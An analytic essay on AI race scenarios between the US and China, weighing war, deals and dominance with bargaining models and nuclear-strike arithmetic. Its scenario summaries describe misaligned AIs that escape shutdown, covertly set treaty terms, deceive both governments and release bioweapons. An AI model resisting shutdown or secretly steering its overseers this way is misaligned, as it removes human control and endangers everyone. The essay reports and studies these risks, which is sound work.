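# What decides whether AI race scenarios end in war, a deal or one power's dominance

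## The published scenarios and how they end

An AI race scenario is a written, step-by-step account of how a contest between states to build the most capable artificial intelligence might unfold and end. In most of them, the United States is ahead in AI (the "leader") and China is behind (the "laggard"). The form is part forecast, part war game and part fiction. Planners in armed forces and at companies such as Shell have written scenarios for decades. Scenarios about AI have been widely read since 2024, when former OpenAI employees began publishing long ones. The best known is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that JD Vance, the US vice president, had read it.

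The published scenarios begin in much the same way. An American company leads its Chinese competitor by some months, AI takes over a growing share of AI research, and both governments come to believe that whoever finishes first could stay dominant for good. Some scenarios end with a treaty and a long boom, some with American supremacy, some with a war between nuclear powers, and one with nearly everybody dead. Since they begin so similarly, most of the difference in their endings has to come from what their authors assume about the events in between.

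### The basic concepts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across the range of cognitive work. Superintelligence is a later stage at which AI outperforms the best humans at virtually all tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. Most of the scenarios can start with much less, namely many copies of an AI that works at high speed and is modestly better than humans across cognitive tasks.

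Takeoff is the period in which AI automates AI research and progress speeds up. AI systems help engineers design better AI systems, which are then better at helping design the next ones. Rendall and colleagues include hardware in this loop, since AI may also improve chips and the factories that make them. A takeoff can last months or many years, and a short one is usually called an "intelligence explosion". Sceptics cited in the same paper reply that even a brilliant idea has to get through procurement and production before it speeds up an economy.

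A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain how such an AI could arise. Developers train a system by rewarding good answers, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, training cannot distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest, so it rewards both. The system ends up with whatever goals scored best in training, and those may differ from the goals in the developers' written specification.

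A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough that its holder could overpower all rivals, whatever they do. The definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also requires that the holder can keep that position indefinitely. This standard is hard to meet against a nuclear power, because the holder must first reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it could accept. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that no particular outcome would automatically follow if the United States reached superintelligence a week before China. The outcome depends on the gap in capability, and China is unlikely to lose its standing as a great power if it always stays nearly level.

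### The scenarios

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. By September 2027 OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that does AI research better than any human, but it is misaligned. Researchers at the company find warning signs, and somebody leaks their memo to the press. A committee of executives and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent two months behind. The story splits into two branches at this vote. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two members changing their votes.

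In the race ending, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and carries on. China, now three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, but the American president refuses because the US is winning. Both countries arm themselves with AI-designed weapons. In 2029 they sign a peace deal that their AIs proposed, but the deal is a sham. The following year the AI that both countries now run releases biological weapons and kills almost everyone.

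The slowdown ending is better, but not as good as its name suggests. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, the president gives the company its American competitors' computing power, and researchers build a series of systems whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain loses its lead because of the pause. Chinese leaders fear that the American advantage in computing power will become insurmountable, so they want a mutual slowdown and consider going to war if they cannot get one. Diplomats discuss war, a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate, but choose none of them. An arms build-up follows. The two sides agree to a treaty only in July 2028, and their AIs have privately set its real terms, which heavily favour America. People become prosperous, and a small committee controls the AIs.

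At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which makes two main changes to the story of *AI 2027*. Three American companies are within a month of one another, instead of one being dominant, and Agent-4 escapes rather than submitting to shutdown. A Chinese theft helps it escape, and it offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American supremacy. In December 2027 an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn of a nuclear response if American AI keeps advancing. The United States retaliates against Iran but does not escalate further, and it signs an arms-control treaty before the end of the year. Enforcing the treaty means switching off about 90% of the world's AI computing power for the first few months. In the long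 run, a US-led world government replaces China's government, and the misaligned AIs get three quarters of outer space.

Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, added a comment to that story saying that the rush from upheaval to grand treaty was a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. He wrote that the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or that there might have been a third world war. He thus thought a deal, dominance or war could follow from the same December.

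The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, appeared in July 2026 and is explicitly a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree on a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Even with the slowdown, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Kokotajlo told Axios that he thought it worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that would probably not listen.

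*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* reasons from incentives instead of telling a story with characters and dates. Its central premise is that access to AI will outweigh every other source of power. Once AI has automated the main bottlenecks of AI research, whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. The paper derives three possible outcomes. In the first, one state gains a decisive strategic advantage. In the second, AI escapes control, and humanity dies out or permanently loses its power. In the third, the laggards see enough of the leader's progress to know that waiting means total loss, so they attack its AI programme and start a war between superpowers. In this model, smaller countries can do little except ally themselves with one superpower and hope for a good outcome.

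That list doesn't include a deal because the paper models a world without international coordination, so the absence of a deal is an assumption rather than a finding. The paper also acknowledges that its predictions weaken if progress stalls before AI can automate AI research, because AI would then no longer outweigh all other factors.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argues for winning the race in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military technology into less than a decade, so a lead of a couple of years would mean dominance even over a rival with nuclear weapons. China could still catch up, in his view, by building power plants and chip factories on a huge scale and stealing American research. He doesn't think a treaty would hold during a tight race because either side could break out of it too easily. He proposes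 instead that an alliance of democracies stay well ahead, then offer other countries a share of the peaceful uses in return for restraint, as the United States did with nuclear technology. He also argues that a two-year lead would allow the leader to spend six months on safety during the takeoff, which would be impossible with a lead of only two months.

That plan works only if China does not attack as it watches the gap open. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if superintelligence promises a decisive military advantage, a rival has a reason to fight before it is too late, and that haste makes the winner more likely to lose control of the AI.

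In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang share Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes but expect rivals to behave differently. A state that built superintelligence could dominate the others, and a state that lost control of its AI would endanger them too. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage such a project, or to threaten to, and the threat could hold everyone back. The paper calls this regime mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The scenario has no set ending, because the standoff lasts until the rivals sign a treaty, one of them builds superintelligence without being stopped, or one attacks.

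### Four endings

Words like "victory" and "peace" are too broad for comparing these scenarios, so the endings need definitions that a reader can apply to a plot.

War means open armed conflict between the leader and the laggard, begun by one of them to stop or win the race. This excludes hacking, sabotage and strikes by third countries, so the Iranian drone attack on the data centre does not count. It would be war if China hit the same building with a missile and the United States then fired missiles at Chinese buildings.

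A deal is an agreement to limit the development or use of AI that both powers keep for as long as breaking it would be tempting. An agreement does not count as a deal if one power's negotiator secretly betrayed that power in making it, even if nobody ever breaks the published terms.

Dominance means that one state holds a decisive strategic advantage and the others have to accept its terms. A state that has fallen behind and sees no hope in fighting may give in without a war, which leads to the same ending as defeat.

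Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Unlike the other three endings, it concerns the relation between humans and machines rather than between states, and it can follow any of them. A war may lead to it because generals hand weapons over to AI to keep up, and in the race ending of *AI 2027* it comes after a treaty. It can also undo a victory. A state with a decisive advantage could, as Rendall and colleagues put it, replace the anarchy of international relations with a hierarchy, but an AI that escapes might take the top place itself.

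All four of the AI Futures Project's endings contain a treaty between the United States and China, but only the treaty in *AI 2040*, the story the project offers as advice, meets the strict definition of a deal. The treaty in the race ending serves two misaligned AIs. In the slowdown ending and the follow-up, China loses under the treaty without its leaders knowing it, so both endings are closer to American dominance.

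### What makes an assumption load-bearing

An assumption is load-bearing if changing it, within a plausible range, changes how a scenario ends. The term comes from military planning. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), which grew out of work at the research organisation RAND, applies it to the assumptions on which a plan's success most depends. Dewar gives the example of a dinner for two on Friday. The assumption that the other person is free is load-bearing, because the dinner can't happen otherwise. Whether it is also vulnerable, meaning that events could overturn it, is a separate question. It is shaky for a first date and fairly safe for a spouse's birthday. The definition used here covers both tests, because the change must also be plausible. It therefore excludes the survival of electricity, which every AI scenario needs but which there is little to learn from doubting.

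Dewar found that the dangerous assumptions are often the ones nobody has written down. In 1987 he and his colleagues examined a proposed American military doctrine and noticed that it rested on an unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. This was reasonable but not guaranteed to hold, and once the planners saw it, they changed the doctrine to deal with the lead explicitly. Dewar also recommends building new scenarios by deliberately breaking such assumptions. The same method works as a test of the AI scenarios, by changing one assumption, keeping the rest, and following the events to see whether the ending changes.

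The dates in these scenarios mostly don't determine how they end. If every event in *AI 2027* happened three years later, with the same two-month lead, the same misaligned system and the same divided committee, the plot would be the same. The AI Futures Project made this point about its follow-up, saying that many of the dynamics would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035 and that the arc of the story depends more on the speed of takeoff than on the year. Dates do matter a great deal to anyone who has to prepare. In one of its 2026 updates, the project moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, the point at which a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work, from late 2029 to mid 2028.

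If AI 2027 kept its starting year but took ten years, instead of about one, to get from automated research to superintelligence, OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent would amount to two months of fairly ordinary progress. At the scenario's original pace, a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, the same lead could amount to eight years or more. With the slower takeoff, DeepCent could copy what it saw, and governments would have time to try out inspections before they had to trust them. Most importantly, Chinese leaders would never face a particular month in which they had to act or lose for good, which would make both the case for attacking and the chance of sudden dominance much weaker.

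The two kinds of assumption overlap somewhat. A later date gives China more time to make its own chips and may bring different people to power in Washington. In such cases, though, the date affects the ending only indirectly, by changing something else, such as the size of the lead or the leaders' attitude to risk. In *AI 2040*, the long delay results from the deal and does not explain why the two governments made one.

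The race scenarios described above all assume that superintelligence could let one state overpower the rest. Without that assumption, most of the motive for war would disappear, along with much of the motive for racing. But because the scenarios share it, it can't explain why they end differently. Aschenbrenner's scenario ends in dominance, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts war as a possible outcome as well, and *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts a standoff. The difference must come from further assumptions about what the lagging state can see of the leader's progress, what it can do about that progress, and whether anyone would believe a promise.

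### Stories and arguments, not data

Nobody has observed a race to superintelligence, so the scenarios are stories and arguments, not data. Counting them doesn't show which ending is likely, even though one group's four endings all include a treaty. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that much of their account is guesswork. They reached the race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and discarded many drafts. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. That outcome may be possible, but the fact that they wrote it is no evidence that it is likely.

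The follow-up comes closest to an experiment because its author deliberately kept the timeline fixed and changed two main things. But it also makes alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important, so if the ending differs, a reader cannot tell which change caused it. Kokotajlo notes that sudden upheaval followed by a treaty happens quite often in the tabletop exercises his group runs, in which people play governments and companies. These exercises are slightly better evidence than one writer's imagination, though the players don't face the real consequences of their decisions.

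The scenarios can lay out a chain of steps in enough detail for others to check each one. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used its five scenarios this way in 2025, to show how assumptions about progress and the concentration of power lead to different policy problems, rather than to predict a single outcome. In one of the five, AI progress levels off, a possibility that the race scenarios mostly leave out.

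| Scenario | Key assumptions | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | A lead of two to three months; the committee keeps using a suspect AI; the United States refuses a pause | Sham treaty, then loss of control and extinction |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The committee slows down; the United States pools its computing power; researchers succeed in aligning the next systems | Treaty on American terms, close to dominance, with a small committee in control |
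| Follow-up by the AI Futures Project | Three American companies within a month of each other; a misaligned AI resists shutdown; Washington holds back after an attack | Treaty, later American dominance on Earth; misaligned AIs keep most of space |
| *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project | Both governments act in time and can verify each other's conduct | A deal that both keep |
| *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* | AI outweighs all other sources of power; the leader's advantage only grows; no international coordination | Dominance, war or loss of control |
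| *Situational Awareness* | A lead of a year or two is decisive even against nuclear weapons; treaties are unstable; American labs can keep their secrets | Dominance by a US-led alliance |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Rivals can detect a bid for sole control and can sabotage it | Standoff, with the ending open |

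## When a power that is falling behind attacks

A war between the leader and the laggard would destroy much that both want. They would do better to agree beforehand to whatever terms the fighting would produce, and keep what the war would have destroyed. So to explain an attack, one has to show not only that the laggard might gain by it, but also why the two sides could not find a bargain that both preferred to war.

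Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, put this puzzle in terms of two people dividing $100. They keep the money if they agree on a split. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each ($50 on average, less the $20 cost), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The more a fight costs, the wider the range of acceptable splits. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, added that the prize doesn't have to be divisible. Two states that want the same piece of land could draw lots for it, with each state's odds matching its chance of winning a war, and avoid the losses of fighting.

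Rational governments can still fail to reach the bargain if they hide things from each other. Before the war of 1904, Russia refused to compromise with Japan because it was almost certain of winning, while Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at about even. Japan could not easily correct the Russians, because they would not have believed boasts about the Japanese army, and revealing its war plan would have spoiled the plan. But even states that know everything about each other can end up at war if one of them is growing stronger.

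### Why a rising power's promises fail

In a preventive war, a state that expects to be weaker later attacks before the balance of power shifts against it. Fearon objected that the usual explanation, that this state would rather fight now than later, leaves out the rising state's incentives. The rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it should offer generous terms and promise to keep them. But nobody can hold it to that promise. Both states know from the start that once it is stronger, it can demand better terms and its rival will have to accept them. The bargain therefore fails because the rising state cannot bind itself to today's terms, which is called a commitment problem.

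On this account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. For China, it would be enough to foresee having to agree to whatever Washington proposed. The argument holds even if the leading state is neither greedy nor deceitful and each side understands the other's motives perfectly, because the leading state will still be tempted to ask for more once it can get more.

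Fearon's example is 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, partly because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. A Russian promise not to do this would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. The fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon doesn't think it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

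Powell worked out how large the shift in power has to be. A rising state can offer its rival everything today, but for tomorrow it can credibly offer only what it could not take back by force. If the rival can get more than that by fighting now, it fights. In the simplest case, the rising state's chance of winning a war goes up by Δ in a single step, and a war permanently destroys a fraction d of everything in dispute. A declining state that cares enough about the future then attacks if

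Δ(1 − d) > d.

If the war would destroy a fifth of everything, the laggard would attack to prevent a rise of just over 25 percentage points in the leader's chance of winning. A decisive strategic advantage could raise that chance by 50 points, from even to near certainty, and the laggard would then attack unless the war destroyed at least a third of everything.

The same 50-point shift could happen peacefully if it came slowly. Spread over ten rounds of bargaining, it amounts to five points a round, and the laggard would attack only if a war destroyed less than about 5% of the total. Otherwise it would concede a little each round and end up just as weak. A slow takeoff can therefore prevent a war and still leave one power dominant.

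Better information does not always prevent war. Powell points to Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted. Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain that no concession it could accept would satisfy him.

### The strike condition

A small model can put these arguments on one scale for the AI race. Its numbers are illustrations and forecast nothing. Let everything the two powers could have in the long run add up to 1. Five quantities describe the laggard's position:

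- b is the probability, as the laggard's government sees it, that the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage if nobody stops it.
- s is the probability that a strike would stop it.
- v is the laggard's share of the future if nobody wins the race.
- t is the share that the leader can credibly guarantee the laggard after winning. A laggard that strikes forfeits this guarantee.
- c is what a strike costs the laggard, including retaliation and the risk of a wider war.

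Suppose the laggard waits. With probability b the leader wins and the laggard gets t. With probability 1 − b nobody wins and it gets v. On average it can expect

bt + (1 − b)v.

Now suppose it strikes. With probability 1 − b the leader would not have won anyway, and the laggard gets v. With probability b the leader would have won, and then everything depends on the strike. It works with probability s, which leaves the laggard with v. Otherwise the leader wins, owes its attacker nothing, and the laggard gets 0. The laggard pays c in every case, so on average it can expect

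(1 − b)v + bsv − c.

Both expressions contain (1 − b)v, which drops out of the comparison. Striking is better when bsv − c is greater than bt, or

b(sv − t) > c.

This is the strike condition. The term in brackets is the laggard's gain from striking if the leader was about to win, which is a chance s of keeping v, minus the guarantee the laggard gives up. The laggard reduces that gain to reflect its doubt that the leader will win at all, then compares the result with the cost of striking.

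In the baseline case, the laggard's government thinks that its rival will probably win (b = 0.8), that a strike would more likely than not succeed (s = 0.6), and that American promises are worthless (t = 0). It expects half of the future if nobody wins (v = 0.5) and would lose a fifth of that half by striking (c = 0.1). The left side of the condition is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24, which exceeds 0.1, so the laggard attacks. It expects 0.24 from striking and 0.10 from waiting.

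The strike also hurts the leader, who could expect 0.90 if the laggard waited but only 0.66 if it attacks, before counting any damage from the war. A guarantee of 0.175 would be just enough to hold the laggard back and would leave the leader with 0.76. Fearon's bargain therefore exists even here, and the two sides miss it only because the laggard would not believe the guarantee.

### How far each assumption has to move

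An assumption's flip point is the value at which the outcome changes if the other assumptions are held fixed. At the flip points below, the laggard no longer attacks.

| Assumption | Baseline | Flip point |
|---|---|---|
| b, belief that the leader will win | 0.8 | falls to one third |
| s, chance that a strike works | 0.6 | falls to 0.25 |
| v, laggard's share if nobody wins | 0.5 | falls to about 0.21 |
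| t, credible guarantee | 0 | rises to 0.175 |
| c, cost of a strike | 0.1 | rises to 0.24 |

A government that put the chance of a decisive advantage at only 40% would still attack. *The Manhattan Trap* names three circumstances in which the laggard would hold back: it does not grasp what superintelligence means, it does not know about the leader's project, or the race is so close that it expects to win. Each of these lowers b. Rendall and colleagues think the first is quite plausible for now, because policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction.

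The flip point for s is so low that the laggard attacks even if it expects the strike to fail more than seven times in ten. Without a guarantee, it loses nothing more than c if the strike fails. Whether s is anywhere near 0.6 is disputed. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at RAND, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious point in the other side's progress at which to attack.

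The cost c is an average over what might follow an attack. If c were 0.05 for a contained strike and 0.45 for a wider war, a one-in-eight chance of the wider war would produce the baseline of 0.10. That chance would have to rise to nearly one half before the laggard held back. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a government might think it could keep an attack limited by using hacking, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again if it could see the other side's AI going through an intelligence explosion.

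The guarantee needs to be worth only about a third of what the laggard would have if nobody won, but even that is hard to make credible. In Fearon's model, a stronger state stops raising its demands at the point where its rival would rather fight than accept them. A rival facing a decisive advantage has no hope of winning a fight, so this limit disappears and the guarantee's value, t, falls to zero unless something else restrains the winner. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that sacrifices made to signal restraint before the victory prove little, because an aggressive leader has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid a preventive war and would make the same sacrifices. The officials who promise restraint may also leave office, or change their minds once overwhelming power is within reach.

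A laggard is easier to reassure when it doubts that the leader will win. A government certain of the leader's victory needs a guarantee of 0.2 to refrain from attacking, while one that thinks the odds are even needs only 0.1. *Demonstrating Restraint* likewise argues that reassurance becomes more feasible when a rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States would get one.

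### How the race ends without a strike

If the laggard doesn't attack, the ending depends on why. If the leader's guarantee reaches 0.175 and the leader keeps it after winning, the ending is a deal, because the leader has accepted a limit on how it uses its AI. The two powers can also agree to stop racing and check that both have stopped, which brings b close to zero. This is also a deal, and a better one for the laggard, which can then expect about half of the future instead of a quarter. Fearon mentions an older remedy from classical European diplomacy, in which states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains so that the rivals had less reason to attack. Similarly, a leader in AI that shared enough of its technology would make a decisive advantage less likely.

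Suppose instead that the leader disperses and fortifies its data centres until a strike has only a 20% chance of working. The left side of the condition falls to 0.08, and the laggard stays at peace. But the laggard still has no guarantee, and it estimates that the leader has an 80% chance of winning, so the likely ending is dominance. The threat of devastating retaliation has the same effect by raising c. Both measures keep the peace by making an attack unlikely to work or ruinous, but the laggard's expected value from waiting remains 0.10.

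One power can also become dominant because the one falling behind underestimates the chance of that happening. The b in the condition is a belief, and it may be wrong. If Chinese leaders put the chance of a decisive advantage at 20% when it is really 80%, they will not strike, and will probably learn of their mistake too late to act on it. If they put it at 80% when no such advantage is possible, they may start a needless war.

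### Other routes to war

The strike condition covers only a deliberate attack by the laggard, so a race that doesn't meet it could still end in war, for example if the leader attacks first. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge preventive war unlikely overall, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A leading state might also attack to escape the expense of staying ahead. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or dictatorship. In that case, Eisenhower wrote, the government would have to consider whether to start the war itself at the best moment.

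Fear of a surprise attack can push both sides to attack. When striking first improves the odds of winning, a state that keeps negotiating gives that advantage to its rival, and Powell shows that this works like any other sudden shift in power. Accidents are another danger. Rendall and colleagues warn that military AI will leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and that a government might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

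Other countries matter too, above all Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could turn a crisis over the island into a war, even if neither side had planned to strike the other's AI programme.

The model also treats each country as a single actor that weighs gains and losses equally. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people gamble to avoid losses, gives a reason to doubt the equal weighing. Countries may not act as single actors either. Powell describes a ruling faction that expects a victorious war to help it stay in power. Such a faction may fight even when both countries would be better off with a settlement, because its opponents at home cannot credibly promise to look after it once it loses office. The model also assumes that the race is already under way, whereas published game-theoretic models such as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*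 (2026) and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treat racing itself as a choice.

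## Whether superintelligence gives a decisive advantage

The strike condition depends on b, the laggard's estimate of the chance that the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Whether such an advantage is really possible determines whether the winner of the race can dominate the others.

The case for a decisive advantage has four premises:

1. Automated research compresses decades of military technology into a few years or less.
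2. The leader can build and field the new weapons quickly.
3. The weapons defeat nuclear retaliation.
4. Rivals cannot copy the weapons, or defend against them, in time.

All four premises have to hold, so moderate confidence in each means much lower confidence in all four together. A government that gave each premise a 75% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of all four at 32%. That is just below the flip point of one third, so the government would not attack if the other numbers stayed at their baseline. To reach the baseline of 80% for all four, it would have to be about 95% sure of each.

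### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive advantage in *Situational Awareness* is the Gulf War of 1991. By his figures, Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and roughly as many troops, tanks and guns as the US-led coalition. Its troops had also dug in, and attackers normally need three to five times as many soldiers as dug-in defenders. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided bombs, sensors, tank sights and early stealth aircraft.

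If superintelligence compressed a century of military technology into a decade, 25 years of progress, equal to the coalition's lead in the Gulf War, would take two and a half years. He therefore thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was. At the same pace, a three-month lead would amount to only two and a half years of technology. For three months to equal the coalition's lead, research would have to run a hundred times as fast as normal.

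Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But these researchers know more about AI than about weapons, and faster invention is only the first of the four premises.

The Gulf War is weaker evidence on the other three. By 1991 the coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, and it bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition wanted only to free Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a starker comparison to the Conquistadors and the Aztecs from *Superintelligence Strategy*, but the Spanish owed much of their victory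 to local allies and smallpox.

### Building and fielding the weapons

Fearon, who set out the bargaining puzzle about war, doubts that AI would overturn the military balance between nuclear powers. In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that a brilliant design for a drone swarm would not be enough. Someone would still have to set up factories and production lines, and then an army would have to learn to use the drones. Each step takes thousands of decisions by people with different goals and information.

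Suppose a weapon takes five years to design and ten to test, build and introduce. If AI made the design instant but didn't speed up the other steps, the weapon would take ten years instead of fifteen.

Aschenbrenner expects AI to speed up industrial production too. Robots would do the factory work and build more robot factories, the economy might grow by tens of per cent a year, and the leader could make billions of drones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure. Their paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), cites research on earlier general-purpose technologies suggesting that countries are unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance, and notes that robotics has progressed comparatively slowly.

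A lead of only a few months would leave no time to build an industrial base, so it could be decisive only through weapons that need little manufacturing. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences could disable older armed forces by hacking, threaten a rival's leaders with a limited number of drones, or develop biological weapons.

### Defeating nuclear retaliation

A nuclear-armed state could destroy the largest cities of a rival that was far ahead in everything else. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet Fearon argues that its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, even by the United States or China. Before 1945, a state that weak would have needed a powerful ally to be as secure. To remove this protection, a leader in AI would have to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them, or intercept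 nearly everything the rival launched.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told Luisa Rodriguez in a 2026 interview that if AI undermines nuclear deterrence, one state could gain unrivalled power to coerce the others. Aschenbrenner thinks AI would undermine it. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones to sabotage nuclear forces, and factories to turn out thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike feasible by the mid-2030s.

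An attacker does not need every part of a first strike to work perfectly. The essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by pimpale, points out that missile defence makes an imperfect first strike more tolerable. Suppose a rival has 200 hidden launchers with one missile each, and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only 13%. If missile defences then have a 90% chance of stopping each surviving missile, the chance that none gets through rises to 82%.

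That still leaves nearly one chance in five of losing a city or more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a condition for when such a gamble pays in an ordinary nuclear standoff:

πV > (1 − π)D + I,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, V the value of success, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attempt. With π at 0.82 and I ignored, a leader would hold back if retaliation seemed more than about four and a half times as bad as total victory seemed good. The paper's own model of the AI race has no such brake, because it assumes that whoever comes second is completely dominated and cannot retaliate. If nuclear forces survive, that assumption is false and the ordinary logic of deterrence returns.

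A real attacker also could not know that its chance was 82%. Fearon stresses that the strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody could rehearse it. The defender could also keep changing what the attacker had to overcome, by adding decoys, moving its launchers at random, cutting its command systems off from outside networks, or keeping missile submarines in large inland lakes. If the attacker had a good missile shield, the defender could turn to nuclear torpedoes or smuggle weapons into the attacker's country in advance. Hacking may not help much against the weapons themselves. An article in Lawfare notes that the first atomic bombs contained no computing equipment and that long-range missiles can run on 1950s technology.

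Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control nuclear weapons, but he doubts that planning around powers nobody can define is useful. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and give the example of viruses, which were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. They compare people speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

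Fearon's case is therefore much stronger against weapons that people can describe today than against ones they can't. But it doesn't show that defences will be ready in time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that work on the US Navy's first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. AI could discover a weakness in such a submarine long before anybody could build a better one.

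### One winner or several

The polarity problem is the question of whether a single superintelligence will shape the future or several will share it. Philosophers posed it about AIs that act for themselves, but their simplest model also fits states that control such AIs. It uses three lengths of time:

- A is the time the leader needs to develop and carry out a disarming attack.
- D is the time the laggard needs to develop a defence.
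- L is the laggard's lag.

The leader attacks A months after its AI becomes powerful enough to begin the work. The laggard starts L months later and is safe after L + D months. One power therefore wins outright if

A < L + D.

Suppose the leader needs 12 months to prepare an attack and the laggard needs 9 to prepare a defence. If the laggard starts two months after the leader, its defence is ready in month 11, just before the attack, and both powers survive. If it starts four months after, its defence is ready in month 13, when the leader has already won. The outcome changes at a lag of three months.

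The lag matters less when attack and defence take very different amounts of time. Suppose the attack takes 12 months. If the defence took 13, the leader would win even with no lead, provided it was the one that attacked. If the defence took one month, the leader would need a lead of more than 11 months. The length of the takeoff doesn't affect the result if it is the same for both sides, but a laggard with fewer chips might take longer, which would add to its lag.

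This model puts the laggard at a disadvantage by assuming that it can't start work on a defence until its own AI is ready. Nuclear powers already have a defence, and their engineers can start improving it now. In the example with the four-month lag, starting two months early would save the laggard. Decoys and isolated networks might be possible on that schedule, but a new class of submarines would not.

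AI would speed up defence too. A hacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed, so the attacker has the edge while each side can find only a few of the many weaknesses in a system. A defender that could find nearly all of them would leave little to attack. Fearon also expects AI to favour the defender in conventional battles, because attackers expose themselves to better-aimed fire as they advance.

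### Is the prize worth racing for?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's, partly because a decisive advantage may be harder to reach than advocates of racing suppose. Advocates seem to assume that AI above a certain level gives its owner power over everyone below that level. But if the advantage depends on the gap between rivals, a state whose AI is at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

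Opening such a gap is hard if more computing power and data bring diminishing returns, because each advance then takes the leader more resources than rivals need to catch up. Rivals can also train their own models on the leader's output, steal its models, or sabotage its work.

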